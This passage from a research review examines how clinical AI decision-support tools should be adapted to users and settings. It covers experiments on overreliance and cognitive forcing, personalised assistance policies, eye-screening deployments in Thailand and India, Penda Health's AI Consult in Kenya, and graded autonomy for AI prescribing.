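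Everett and colleagues added years of experience to their analysis and found that it made no significant difference. Adding experience in this way tests whether experienced physicians score higher or lower overall, not whether the AI helps them more or less than it helps new physicians. To test that, researchers have to compare the AI's effect in the two groups (an interaction test), which takes a much larger sample. When the groups are the same size, estimating the difference between their effects as precisely as the overall effect takes about four times as many people.

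*The virtual reference radiologist* (Siepmann, Huppertz and colleagues, 2024) is too small a study to show reliably whether GPT-4 helps some radiologists more than others. Six trainee radiologists, two at each of three levels of experience, read 40 imaging studies alone and then read them again with GPT-4. The least experienced improved most, as Siepmann and colleagues had expected. But the group's correct readings rose only from 181 to 188 out of 240, which was not a significant change, and seven extra correct readings are too few to compare across three levels. Because the reading with GPT-4 always came second, some of the improvement may also have come from having seen the images before.

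### What these experiments can show about uniform design

Nearly all of these experiments compare an AI system with no AI, so at best they show who should have the system. To show whether different people need different versions of it, an experiment has to compare at least two versions and report which works better for whom, as trials of tailored advice try to do.

Tschandl and colleagues came close to testing whether people with different levels of experience do best with different AI displays. They tried several kinds of help, including three AI displays: the list of seven probabilities, a single probability that the lesion was malignant, and a set of similar pictures with known diagnoses. Of these three, only the list improved on unaided accuracy. They then studied the effect of experience for the list alone, so experts might have done better with another kind of help. Everett and colleagues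 had two versions, AI first and AI second, and a larger trial of the same kind could show whether new and experienced physicians do best with different versions.

Since no label predicted who would gain, Yu and colleagues suggest testing each radiologist with the AI on realistic cases before deciding whether to give it to them. This would avoid stereotyping people by seniority, but regression to the mean would again be a problem, because many of the radiologists with the largest gains in the test will have been lucky, and on average their gains will shrink afterwards. A hospital would have to use a long test or discount the results, and might have to repeat the test whenever the supplier updated the model.

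Laboratory tasks also fix things that vary in a hospital. The experimenter often decides how common the disease is and how often the AI is wrong, and the mammogram figures show how much the AI's error rate can affect the gap between beginners and experts. Most participants know that no patient depends on their answer, and they usually have no colleague to ask and no other scans waiting. In some experiments the advice appears before participants have looked at the case, whereas doctors normally look at a case before asking a colleague's opinion. Gaube and colleagues suggest that showing AI advice only on request might reduce overreliance, but everyone in their experiment received the advice automatically.

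GPT-4 and CheXpert are several generations old. If newer systems make fewer mistakes, the average difference between users who resist bad advice and users who follow it should shrink, but people may also become less watchful when mistakes are rare. A short experiment can't show which effect is larger. Yu and colleagues could not test whether their radiologists got better at using the AI during the experiment, because they had shuffled the order of the conditions. A radiologist who uses the same software every day for a year may learn which findings it tends to get wrong. Beginners may learn this more slowly than experts, or faster because they have fewer habits to change.

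## Experiments on whether adapting the AI to the user helps

Few experiments have given beginners and experts the same two versions of an AI system and checked which works better for each group. But researchers have varied the wording of the AI's advice, when it appears, and whether it appears.

### Matching the tone to the clinician

Calisto and colleagues, in a 2023 conference paper and a 2025 journal paper, studied a breast-imaging AI that worded its advice either assertively or suggestively for clinicians with different levels of experience. Zhu and colleagues cite this work as evidence against one-size-fits-all design. In their summary, junior clinicians benefit from assertive guidance because it gives them structure, while experts prefer suggestive support because it respects their autonomy and experience.

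For experts, this is a result about preference, not accuracy, so it leaves open whether matching the tone to seniority reduces errors.

Matching the AI's tone to the clinician's seniority could plausibly help. Assertive wording presumably gets clinicians to follow the advice more often, which helps if the AI is right more often than the clinician in the cases where the wording changes the clinician's mind. That is more likely with a junior than with an expert. Matching tone to seniority therefore makes most sense when the AI is better than the juniors but worse than the experts. If the AI were better than both, assertive wording would probably suit everyone.

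Tailoring a system in this way risks giving the firmest advice to the people least able to reject it. In the mammography experiment, wrong suggestions misled inexperienced radiologists most, even though the wording was not designed to press them to agree.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing interrupts a person's quick, habitual judgement at the moment of decision so that they analyse the case. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where people use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to do this.

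Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried it on AI advice with 199 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested both, with explanations. Its suggestions were right for three-quarters of the meals. For the rest, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

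Some participants saw the AI's advice immediately. With cognitive forcing, participants had to click a button to see it, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds. Each participant tried two arrangements, and some worked without AI for comparison.

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice right away found the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people with forcing and 49% for people with no AI. Forcing reduced overreliance, lowering the share who picked the AI's wrong ingredient from 64% to 48%, but people with no AI still did much better on these meals.

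Across all the meals, people found the right ingredient 56% of the time without forcing and 57% with it, which is not a significant difference. Since a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, these figures imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% on the meals the AI got right. That drop could be due to chance. If it is real, forcing improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time, so it would make people less accurate with an AI that was right 90% of the time.

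When the AI was wrong about a meal, people also tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions* warns that too much friction can increase mental effort and reduce performance and trust.

Buçinca and colleagues then asked whether forcing helped everyone equally. They used a short questionnaire to measure "need for cognition", a person's taste for effortful thinking, and split the participants at the median score. The table shows the results for meals where the AI was wrong.

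| | Advice shown immediately | With forcing |
|---|---|---|
| High need for cognition: found the right ingredient | 8% | 29% |
| Low need for cognition: found the right ingredient | 9% | 26% |
| High need for cognition: followed the AI's ingredient | 77% | 57% |
| Low need for cognition: followed the AI's ingredient | 50% | 37% |
| High need for cognition: also chose the best replacement | 2% | 11% |
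| Low need for cognition: also chose the best replacement | 3% | 6% |

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that cognitive forcing mainly helped people who like effortful thinking, and warn that it could widen the gap between them and everyone else. Forcing made both groups significantly better at finding the right ingredient, but it significantly improved the complete answer, ingredient and replacement together, only among those who like effortful thinking.

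However, an effect that is significant in one group but not in another may still be the same size in both, and Buçinca and colleagues reported no test of whether the gains differed. Forcing raised the share of complete answers by nine points in the high group and three in the low group. By a rough calculation from the published margins of error, chance would produce a difference of at least six points about 13% of the time. For finding the right ingredient, the gains were 21 and 17 points, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 60% of the time. The finding is a good reason to run a larger experiment, but it isn't strong enough to justify designing two versions of a product.

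The high group trusted the AI less with forcing (3.56 out of 5, against 3.89 without it) and liked the system less. The low group's ratings did not change significantly. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest, but did not test, that stricter forcing might suit people who enjoy effort less, since they may need it more and seem to mind it less. The result also points to a risk in configurable systems, because the people most likely to switch forcing off gained at least as much from it as anybody else.

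### Choosing the help for each person

Software can try several kinds of help and learn which works, instead of sorting people by a questionnaire. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues did this in 2024 with reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its actions. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. For each decision, the software chooses among no help, an explanation, help that appears on a click, and the AI's recommendation. Participants assigned exercises to fictional characters, choosing from two options each time.

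That method learns from stored records, so it first needs a period in which people receive every kind of help, including kinds that may suit them badly. This is another drawback of personalisation. A hospital might accept such a period for a harmless exercise but not for real diagnoses.

Software could also adapt to how much a person relies on AI. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues varied when the advice appeared and how much time people had, and measured accuracy, speed and overreliance. In pilot studies, many people had said they either ignored the AI or relied on it heavily, so the researchers tried to predict how much someone would overrely on it in the second half of the session from their behaviour in the first half.

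Tailoring help to how much people overrely on the AI is more promising than tailoring it to seniority, because overreliance is the behaviour the software is meant to change. But tailoring is justified only if people who overrely do best with a different kind of help from everyone else. If making people answer first improves results for those who overrely and only slows the others by a few seconds, a designer could reasonably do it for everybody.

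Bhatt and colleagues adapted the help while people worked. One version of their tool, Modiste, finds earlier cases similar to the current one and checks how often the person was wrong on them with each kind of help. It usually offers the kind that led to the fewest errors, but sometimes tries another to collect more data. It needs no earlier records or personal details about the person to start.

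Eighty people recruited online took part in the test of Modiste. Thirty of them identified animals in 100 pictures, alone, with a computer model's prediction, or with a summary of how other people had labelled the picture. The other 50 answered 60 multiple-choice questions on elementary mathematics, biology, computer science and American foreign policy, alone or with an answer from a language model. The main measure was the error rate over each person's last ten answers.

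With the pictures, the version of Modiste that compares similar cases led to significantly fewer errors than any fixed kind of help, and fewer than a policy that Bhatt and colleagues built by majority vote from ten people's earlier results. But each arrangement had only five people, and Bhatt and colleagues had designed the task so that no single kind of help would always be best. They corrupted some of the pictures so that the model was reliable for deer and cats, and the summary of other people's labels was reliable for horses and frogs.

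Every participant needed the model for corrupted pictures of deer and other people's labels for corrupted pictures of frogs, so one well-chosen rule based on the picture could have served nearly everybody. Modiste beat the majority-vote policy, but perhaps only because that policy had learned the rule badly. Although the experiment is good evidence for adapting help to the case, it is much weaker evidence for adapting it to the person.

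The quiz was a better test of differences between people, since somebody who is good at mathematics may know little about foreign policy. People made fewer errors on it with Modiste than when working alone, but on average they did no better than when they were always shown the language model's answer. Most participants did better with the model's help. Modiste did learn to withhold that help from some people on mathematics, the one topic where the model was weak, and results varied less from person to person. Bhatt and colleagues plotted the policies for ten people and all ten were different, though that does not necessarily mean they were better.

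Bhatt and colleagues also ran simulations based on the error patterns of 20 real people. For simulated quiz-takers who needed help on some topics but not others, Modiste's error rate was within five percentage points of the best possible, compared with 12 points for always showing the model's answer. For those who did equally well with or without help, every policy gave nearly the same result, as the formula for the gain from tailoring predicts.

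The language model in the quiz is several generations old. If accuracy is all that matters, there would be little reason to hide a model's answers from any user if it rarely missed a question at this level. Modiste also requires immediate feedback on whether each answer was right. An online quiz can provide that, but a radiologist may wait weeks for a biopsy result and may never learn the correct diagnosis for many patients.

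A much larger project, *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025), compared two methods of choosing assistance in online tutoring. One learned which kind worked best for students overall, while the other took account of each student's ability, response time and other characteristics. Judged on stored data, the first method may do about as well as the second and may find an effective policy sooner. Stored data can't fully replace a new trial, but with so many students, some sign of a large benefit from personalisation in this system should have appeared.

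### Whether personal characteristics are a guide

Designers who can't observe someone's performance often use a profile instead. Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, tested whether the usual contents of a profile matter for explanations. They asked 149 people to check an AI's labels of online comments as toxic or non-toxic. The system highlighted the words that had most influenced each decision and showed the weight of each. Participants could correct the label or the weights, and had 20 minutes to check up to 100 comments.

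Nimmo and colleagues recorded age, gender, previous experience with AI and five personality traits. They tested whether these predicted how much people engaged with the explanations, how much they trusted the system, how well they thought they understood it, and how well they actually understood it. Only actual understanding had reliable predictors. Older people scored lower, by about two points out of 15 for a 30-year difference in age. People who scored higher on openness, meaning they were more curious and receptive to new ideas, also understood less. Age and the personality traits together explained about 11% of the differences in understanding.

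Nimmo and colleagues conclude that lay users may be "much more similar to each other than they are different", and question whether it is worth personalising explanations by such fine details. Yu and colleagues had earlier tried to predict which radiologists would gain from AI, and failed in a similar way.

This is a fair warning about personality profiles, but it provides little evidence about expertise. Nearly all the participants rated their experience with AI between 1 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. A study with hardly any experts can't show whether experts and beginners need different explanations.

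Nimmo and colleagues also gave everyone the same type of explanation, so they could not measure the gain from tailoring. For example, two groups might both score 10 out of 15 with highlighted words, but one of them would score 13 with a set of similar comments instead. The study would find no difference between the groups, even though tailoring would help. The age difference also does not show that older people need another kind of explanation.

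Some developers have nevertheless used very detailed profiles. *Towards a Unified User Modeling Language for Engineering Human Centered AI Systems* (Conrardy, Capozucca and Cabot, 2025) proposes a standard format for recording a user's age, skills, disabilities, personality, culture, religion, goals and current mood. The researchers gave such profiles to a chatbot and asked it how to gain muscle. It recommended seated exercises for a 30-year-old man who could not move his legs and light resistance training for an 80-year-old man.

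The seated exercises are a convincing example of tailoring, because a man who can't use his legs can't follow advice to do squats. This doesn't show that recording his religion or mood would improve the advice. Conrardy and colleagues acknowledge that they need a user study, and suggest letting participants choose between the ordinary and the personalised answers. Their choices would show which answers they prefer, but a study of exercise advice should also check whether participants get stronger or hurt themselves.

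### Physicians and a failing AI

The experiments so far mostly kept the AI's accuracy constant. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) lowered it during the task. Participants first read that the system was 96% accurate. The 48 participants then classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The AI's answers, fixed in advance, were right 90% of the time in the first block, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last block, participants also saw pictures of sound waves from different recordings than the ones they heard, as an extra clue that something was badly wrong.

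The paper calls all the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Another 19 were residents, who practise under supervision, and 11 were more experienced doctors.

Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The others had to listen and give their own answer first, and could change it after seeing the AI's. Requiring people to answer first is one of the kinds of forcing that Buçinca and colleagues used, and it also let Schlicker and colleagues measure how well people did without help.

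Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they would have scored higher by accepting every answer from the AI. In the other three, they did better than the AI but worse than people answering unaided, so they would have been better off ignoring it. Unaided accuracy did not fall significantly, so the later recordings were apparently no harder.

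Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said they had noticed.

Forcing people to answer before they saw the AI's answer did not help. The AI was wrong about every recording in the last block, so anyone who changed an answer to match it gave up a correct one. In that block, people who had answered first were right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted the opposite. By a rough calculation, the gap in that block alone could be due to chance, so it is too early to say that forcing does harm, but it clearly failed to protect people from the AI's errors.

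Forcing may have worked better with the meals because people could check the answer themselves. Someone who looks again at the photograph may see the bread that the AI missed. A faint heart murmur is harder to be sure about, especially after reading that the AI is 96% accurate. People who answered first became less confident in their initial answers as the experiment went on, even though those answers were no worse. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that these participants wrongly doubted themselves instead of the AI. Everett and colleagues' trial with GPT-4 also found no advantage in having physicians answer first.

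By contrast, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes a study in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. The effect was particularly strong when physicians first saw an explanation written by a language model. The heart-sound system gave one-word answers, which may be easier to resist than a fluent argument. Having people answer before they see the AI's recommendation may therefore help only with some systems, whoever the user is.

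### Failures common to most users

If nearly everybody makes the same mistake for the same reason, one change to the system may fix it for all of them, leaving little for tailoring to add. Following wrong AI advice seems to be at least partly such a mistake. Digital Health Insights, a trade publication, reports two experiments in which doctors kept trusting an AI's wrong classification of patients despite evidence against it. In one, the doctors also failed to notice that the treatment had no effect. An earlier study by the same researchers found much the same in laypeople, so medical training apparently gave little protection.

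Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound results didn't change when they adjusted for work experience and for how good people thought they were at listening to hearts. This is limited evidence of a universal failing because, like Everett and colleagues' analysis of experience, it didn't test for an interaction, which would show whether the effect differed with experience. The 11 experienced doctors would also be too few for such a test. The mammography experiment found that beginners resisted wrong advice much less well than experts. The tendency may be common to nearly all users but stronger in beginners.

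A decline in the AI's accuracy would also be difficult for anybody to notice. Suppose a physician classifies 75% of heart sounds correctly and makes mistakes unrelated to the AI's. When the AI is right 90% of the time, the two will disagree on about three recordings in ten. When its accuracy drops to 60%, they will disagree on four or five. One or two extra disagreements in ten cases could easily be due to chance, and the physician can't tell which of the two was wrong. Adapting the wording or explanation to the physician would not supply that information.

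A hospital could detect the same decline more easily, because over 400 readings by many physicians it would raise the number of disagreements from about 120 to 180, far more than chance would explain. Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers use monitoring tools to look for such shifts, and that the AI display its uncertainty. Both measures would help students and senior doctors. They also fit Crootof and colleagues' argument for regulating the person, the machine and the organisation as one system. The EU AI Act calls for an overseer to monitor a high-risk system for faults, but these results suggest that even a competent overseer working alone will often miss them.

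Monitoring can show that an AI has become less reliable across hundreds of patients, but not that it is wrong about a particular patient. The hospital still depends on the physician to catch those mistakes, and differences between physicians may matter again. Buçinca and colleagues propose reserving the strongest forcing for the few decisions where software predicts that it will improve the result. The software would base this prediction on the AI's uncertainty about the case and on how much the user likes mental effort. The AI's uncertainty is probably easier to use, since the software can estimate it without a questionnaire or a record of the physician's past mistakes. But if the AI is wrong and its estimated uncertainty is low, it would not trigger the forcing.

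## What observation of AI in clinics and hospitals shows

Laboratory experiments on AI advice start with a usable image, but a nurse in a busy clinic has to take the photograph first, perhaps with a slow internet connection and patients waiting. Researchers who have watched AI systems in such places, or studied the work closely before anyone installed one, report more about settings than about differences between individual users.

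### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, can lead to blindness if it isn't caught early. When Google took its screening model for the disease to Thailand, the country had around 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). The health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year, or about 13,500 patients per specialist a year.

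Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, which could take up to ten weeks in all. Google's model detected retinopathy with more than 90% accuracy and could in principle give a result in under ten minutes, before the patient went home.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that tried the model. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject any image below a certain standard, to avoid unreliable results. But the nurses screened dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the model rejected more than a fifth of their images. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses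 were frustrated when they thought a rejected image showed a healthy eye, and some lost time retaking or editing images.

The clinics also had to upload every image for processing, and several had poor connections. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

The model's accuracy figure reflects none of this. If a model rejects a fifth of patients' images and is right about 95% of the rest, only 76% of patients get a correct answer on the day. If clinics across Thailand had met the ministry's target and referred a fifth of their patients because of bad photographs, those referrals alone would have sent 540,000 people a year to specialists, or 2,700 for each specialist.

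Most of these problems affected every nurse in a clinic, and better lighting or a faster connection would have helped them all. But the nurses differed in how well they could read the images. Most felt able to tell whether an eye was diseased, though Beede and colleagues quote one who could see that an image was not normal but didn't "know what to call it". Google considered training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases. That would presumably work better for some nurses than for others, but nobody reported testing it.

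Google changed what happened to rejected images. Beede (2020), the lead researcher, explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that eye specialists began to review these images alongside the patient's records, whereas previously the clinic had automatically referred every such patient. The reviews used some of the specialist time that the AI was meant to save, but they spared some patients an unnecessary journey. Neither the model nor what the nurses saw on screen had to change.

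Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, treats the Thai study as one of several cases in which responsibility for clinical AI was unclear or poorly organised. The rejected images can be understood this way, since the developer controlled the quality threshold, each clinic controlled its lighting, and the people running the study controlled the referral rule. A nurse could retake the photograph but had no authority over any of the three.

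### What later eye-screening programmes did

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports the model's accuracy on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The model detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the regional retina specialists who checked each image. The model and the specialists each correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients to a specialist because of eye disease, poor eyesight or ungradable images. The model was therefore at least as accurate as the specialists, which suggests that much of the trouble it had caused in the clinics came from how it fitted into the work there.

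Poor images remained a problem elsewhere. Brant, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked about 1% of the photographs from a programme run by the Aravind Eye Hospital, after the AI was in routine use. The sample covered 4,537 patients at 45 sites. The AI classified 947 images (20.9%) as ungradable for retinopathy, while human graders classified only 596 (13.1%) as ungradable. The graders could therefore read at least 351 of the images that the AI rejected, more than a third.

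A lower quality threshold would let the AI grade more of these images, but probably with more mistakes. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the clinic. A patient whose image is rejected loses half an hour if a specialist works down the corridor. But a patient in a village a day's journey from the nearest specialist may never go, so a less certain answer from the AI could be better than none.

Many published accuracy figures leave this problem out. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025), a meta-analysis, cites a review in which nearly 31 studies from low- and middle-income countries had excluded ungradable images from their results. The meta-analysis found that AI screening gets more patients to attend their referral appointments, but the studies it included also lacked data on ungradable images.

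Other programmes tried to reduce the number of patients who drop out between the photograph and the treatment. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* (2026) reviews two such trials. In the first, ACCESS, young people with diabetes either had an AI eye examination during their ordinary diabetes visit or received a referral and education. Everyone in the first group completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of the second. In the second trial, in Rwanda, patients either heard the AI-supported result immediately or waited for a person to grade the image. Of those who heard immediately, 51.5% attended the follow-up appointment, compared with 39.6% of those who waited.

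These results are some of the best evidence for fitting AI to a setting, because they measure what patients did. They can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of speed, since a specialist who read images on the spot might have done as well, though clinics that are short of specialists can't offer that. Nearly half of the Rwandan patients who got their results immediately still didn't attend, presumably for reasons that no screening software can remove.

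Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* concludes that developers should test AI in the real environment, design it around the people who use it, and keep monitoring it after launch because patients and conditions change. The company later licensed the model to partners in India and Thailand, who plan to provide 6 million free screenings over ten years.

### Configuring a chest X-ray tool

Google's researchers learned about the clinics' lighting after the model was in the clinics. Hubert Zając, a computer scientist at the University of Copenhagen, tried to work out beforehand what a hospital would need to adjust. *It Takes a Village to Raise Clinical AI* (Zając, 2024) draws on observation, interviews and design sessions with medical staff in Denmark and Kenya, part of a project to build one chest X-ray tool for radiologists in both countries.

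Zając lists five features of clinical practice that affect what the tool should do: medical knowledge, the type of clinic, the user's expertise, the patient's context, and the user's situation at that moment. Designers and hospitals can adjust four features of the tool in response: its medical focus (which findings it looks for), its functionality (what it does with them), its decision threshold (the confidence required to raise an alarm), and its method of explanation. Zając wants hospitals to set some of these before use and clinicians to be able to change others while they work. In this report's terms, such a system is configurable rather than adaptive.

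This invented example uses Zając's dimensions. A rural clinic and a large hospital receive the same tool. At the clinic, a general clinician reads the X-rays and can send difficult ones to a radiologist in the city. The hospital has its own radiologists.

| Feature of the tool | Rural clinic | Large hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Medical focus | Tuberculosis, pneumonia and other common reasons for a visit | Small tumours and other findings that a tired radiologist might miss |
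| Functionality | Picks out patients whose X-rays need a radiologist's opinion | Compares the X-ray with earlier ones and checks the finished report |
| Decision threshold for tuberculosis | Low, so that it misses few cases | High, so that it interrupts less often |
| Explanation | Marks the area and describes the finding in words | Marks the area only when the radiologist asks |

The threshold is the easiest of these to put into numbers. Suppose that at the low threshold the tool catches 95% of tuberculosis cases and wrongly flags 20% of patients without the disease, while at the high threshold it catches 80% and wrongly flags 3%. In the rural clinic, 100 of every 1,000 patients have tuberculosis. Lowering the threshold there catches 15 more cases per 1,000 patients and adds 153 false alarms, about ten for each extra case. In the hospital, only two of every 1,000 patients have the disease.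 The same change catches 0.3 more cases per 1,000 patients and adds about 170 false alarms, more than 560 for each extra case.

The clinic would probably accept ten false alarms to find one more person with tuberculosis, and the hospital would probably refuse 560. This calculation doesn't depend on who reads the X-ray, so two clinicians with very different experience would want roughly the same threshold in the same clinic, although an expert can dismiss a false alarm faster. In this case, fitting the tool to the clinic requires only the local rate of the disease, which is much easier to find out than whether a particular radiologist will benefit from AI.

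The situation and the patient matter more while the tool is in use. A hospital radiologist alone at three in the morning with forty X-rays waiting may want the tool to put emergencies first, but may want it to point out subtle findings the next afternoon. A warning about fluid on the lungs is useful for a patient who has just arrived, but not for one whose doctors have been treating the fluid for a week. Zając proposes five uses, including sorting X-rays by urgency, helping with difficult cases, comparing old images with new ones, and distributing X-rays according to the reader's expertise. The last resembles learning to defer, except that it divides the work between people.

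Configuration has limits that developers set long before a hospital buys the tool. Zając found that choices made before anyone labels the training images determine what the system can later do. For example, if the images are labelled only "abnormal", no setting will make the tool identify tuberculosis. Configurable tools are also hard to test. If each of the four features has only three options, there are 81 combinations, and a hospital will have tested hardly any of them on its own patients. Zając's research shows what clinicians in the two countries thought a tool should do, but it did not compare diagnoses made with configured and fixed tools.

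### Checking a feeding tube

*Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration in Healthcare* (Thieme, Rajamohan and colleagues, 2024) looked at a much narrower task, in which doctors use a chest X-ray to check where a nasogastric tube has gone. The tube carries food or medicine through the nose to the stomach, and feeding a patient through a tube that has ended up in a lung can kill them. Thieme and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft or at London hospitals and universities, interviewed 15 clinical stakeholders about how an intensive care unit does this check, with some comparison to stroke care.

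They cite estimates that the UK uses about a million of these tubes a year, that up to 3% go into the airways, and that up to 40% of those cause complications, which would mean at most 12,000 complications a year. Several teams had already built models that detect misplaced tubes. In one study, a model could tell tubes in the lung from others almost perfectly on the usual statistical measure. When five clinicians used it on 335 X-rays, their decisions about whether to feed the patient were right 78% of the time, compared with 69% without it. The improvement is worthwhile, but the clinicians' accuracy was still well below what the model's own performance might suggest.

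How a hospital should use such a model depends on who acts on the X-ray and when. If a junior doctor decides at night whether to start feeding, and a radiologist writes the formal report the next morning, an alert to the radiologist could come hours too late. The junior doctor would get it in time, but might be less able than the radiologist to recognise a false alarm. False alarms would be common. If 30 of every 1,000 tubes are misplaced, a model that classifies 95% of each kind correctly will flag about 28 misplaced tubes and 48 correctly placed ones.

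Thieme and colleagues found that choosing the stage of the work, the user and the design involved trade-offs of this kind, and they recommend mapping the benefits and risks of each option before building anything. They also argue for making the AI part of safeguards the hospital already has, such as guidelines and routine reviews of information, and against treating it as a separate thing that a human must verify. This fits Crootof and colleagues' case for treating the person and the machine as one system. The advice comes from interviews, though, and Thieme and colleagues had no installed system to test it on.

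### Penda Health's clinics in Kenya

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, adapted an AI tool to its own work and measured the results. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, AI Consult, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o to look for mistakes in the electronic record as the clinician filled it in. The team gave the model instructions based on Kenyan guidelines and local conditions.

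The tool gave feedback at set points in the visit, so clinicians did not have to remember to ask for help. It showed green if it found no problem, yellow for a concern that the clinician could open or ignore, and red for a serious concern that the clinician had to look at before continuing. The clinician still made every decision, so this was decision support with AI in the loop. Every clinician got the same interface, and how much it interrupted them depended on the case.

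Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool at 15 clinics. Independent physicians who rated a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. The tool prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18 and a treatment error in about one in 14. These figures imply that clinicians without it made diagnostic errors in roughly a third of visits and treatment errors in more than half. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups.

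This is good evidence that a well-fitted tool can reduce errors in ordinary care. It is weaker evidence that the fitting was responsible, because the study compared the tool with no tool, rather than with a plain chatbot or a version without the Kenyan guidelines. Korom and colleagues say the results depended on fitting the tool to the workflow and actively encouraging clinicians to use it. This is plausible, since a warning can't prevent an error if nobody reads it. But staff also gained experience with the tool while Penda was encouraging them, so the study can't separate the effects of experience and encouragement.

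OpenAI staff co-wrote the paper. The physicians rated the visits from written records, which may not capture everything that happened. Penda and PATH, a global health organisation, therefore planned a randomised trial to track what happens to patients. GPT-4o is also several generations old. A newer model might catch more errors, or might need less instruction about local guidelines, in which case adapting it to Kenya would add less.

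### Varying the oversight by task and stage

In Penda's clinics, a person made every decision. Newer systems can write an order, message a patient or start a series of tasks, so a hospital has to choose how much they may do before someone approves it. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a five-level scale for this. The examples in the table are invented.

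| Level | What the system does | Example with medicines |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Provides information | Lists known interactions between two drugs |
| A1, advisory decision support | Recommends something | Suggests a lower dose |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action that a person must authorise | Writes the prescription for a doctor to sign |
| A3, bounded delegated action | Acts within limits, without approval for each case | Renews a stable patient's prescription |
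| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manages care over time and adapts as it goes | Adjusts a patient's insulin over several months |

The most important steps are from A1 to A2 and from A2 to A3. At A2, the system starts to prepare actions it could carry out, and a person must give explicit, informed approval for each one. At A3, that approval is no longer necessary.

The scale resembles the ten levels of automation that Shneiderman criticised, but Liu and Liu assign each level to one task and one action in a particular workflow, not to a whole product. The same software could be at A3 for renewing a skin cream and at A1 for starting chemotherapy. Liu and Liu also want hospitals to record what each system may do and under what conditions, and to downgrade or suspend it when those conditions aren't met. For example, a system might drop from A3 to A2 over a weekend when nobody is available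 to review its decisions.

The scale applies context-sensitive design to authority, but it doesn't distinguish between reviewers. An approval at A2 counts the same whether it comes from a specialist with ten minutes or a resident with ten seconds. Liu and Liu do propose controls to make human review effective, and they acknowledge that placing a system on the scale does not show that it is safe. They call for independent tests, including tests of whether people agree on a system's level.

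Utah is trying a version of this with real patients in a pilot that began on 5 October 2026. An AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical treatments. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. On Liu and Liu's scale, the pilot starts at A2 and moves to A3 after 100 patients. Utah already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions.

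The narrow list of treatments limits the harm, and it makes sense to watch a new system closely at first. But 100 patients is a small sample for detecting rare mistakes. If the physician finds no serious errors among them, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 patients with no serious errors, it could still be as high as 0.6%.

The stages also depend on the number of patients rather than the type of case, so the first patient with a rash that looks like acne but isn't could be patient 501 and get the lightest review. Sending unusual cases to a physician at every stage would address this, as long as the AI could recognise them. The physician's attention may also fade after a long run of correct prescriptions, as Crootof and colleagues would expect.

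### Whether anyone keeps watching

Utah's pilot at least specifies some review for as long as it runs. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. In response, the reviewers proposed a six-point checklist that runs from the first design to maintenance.

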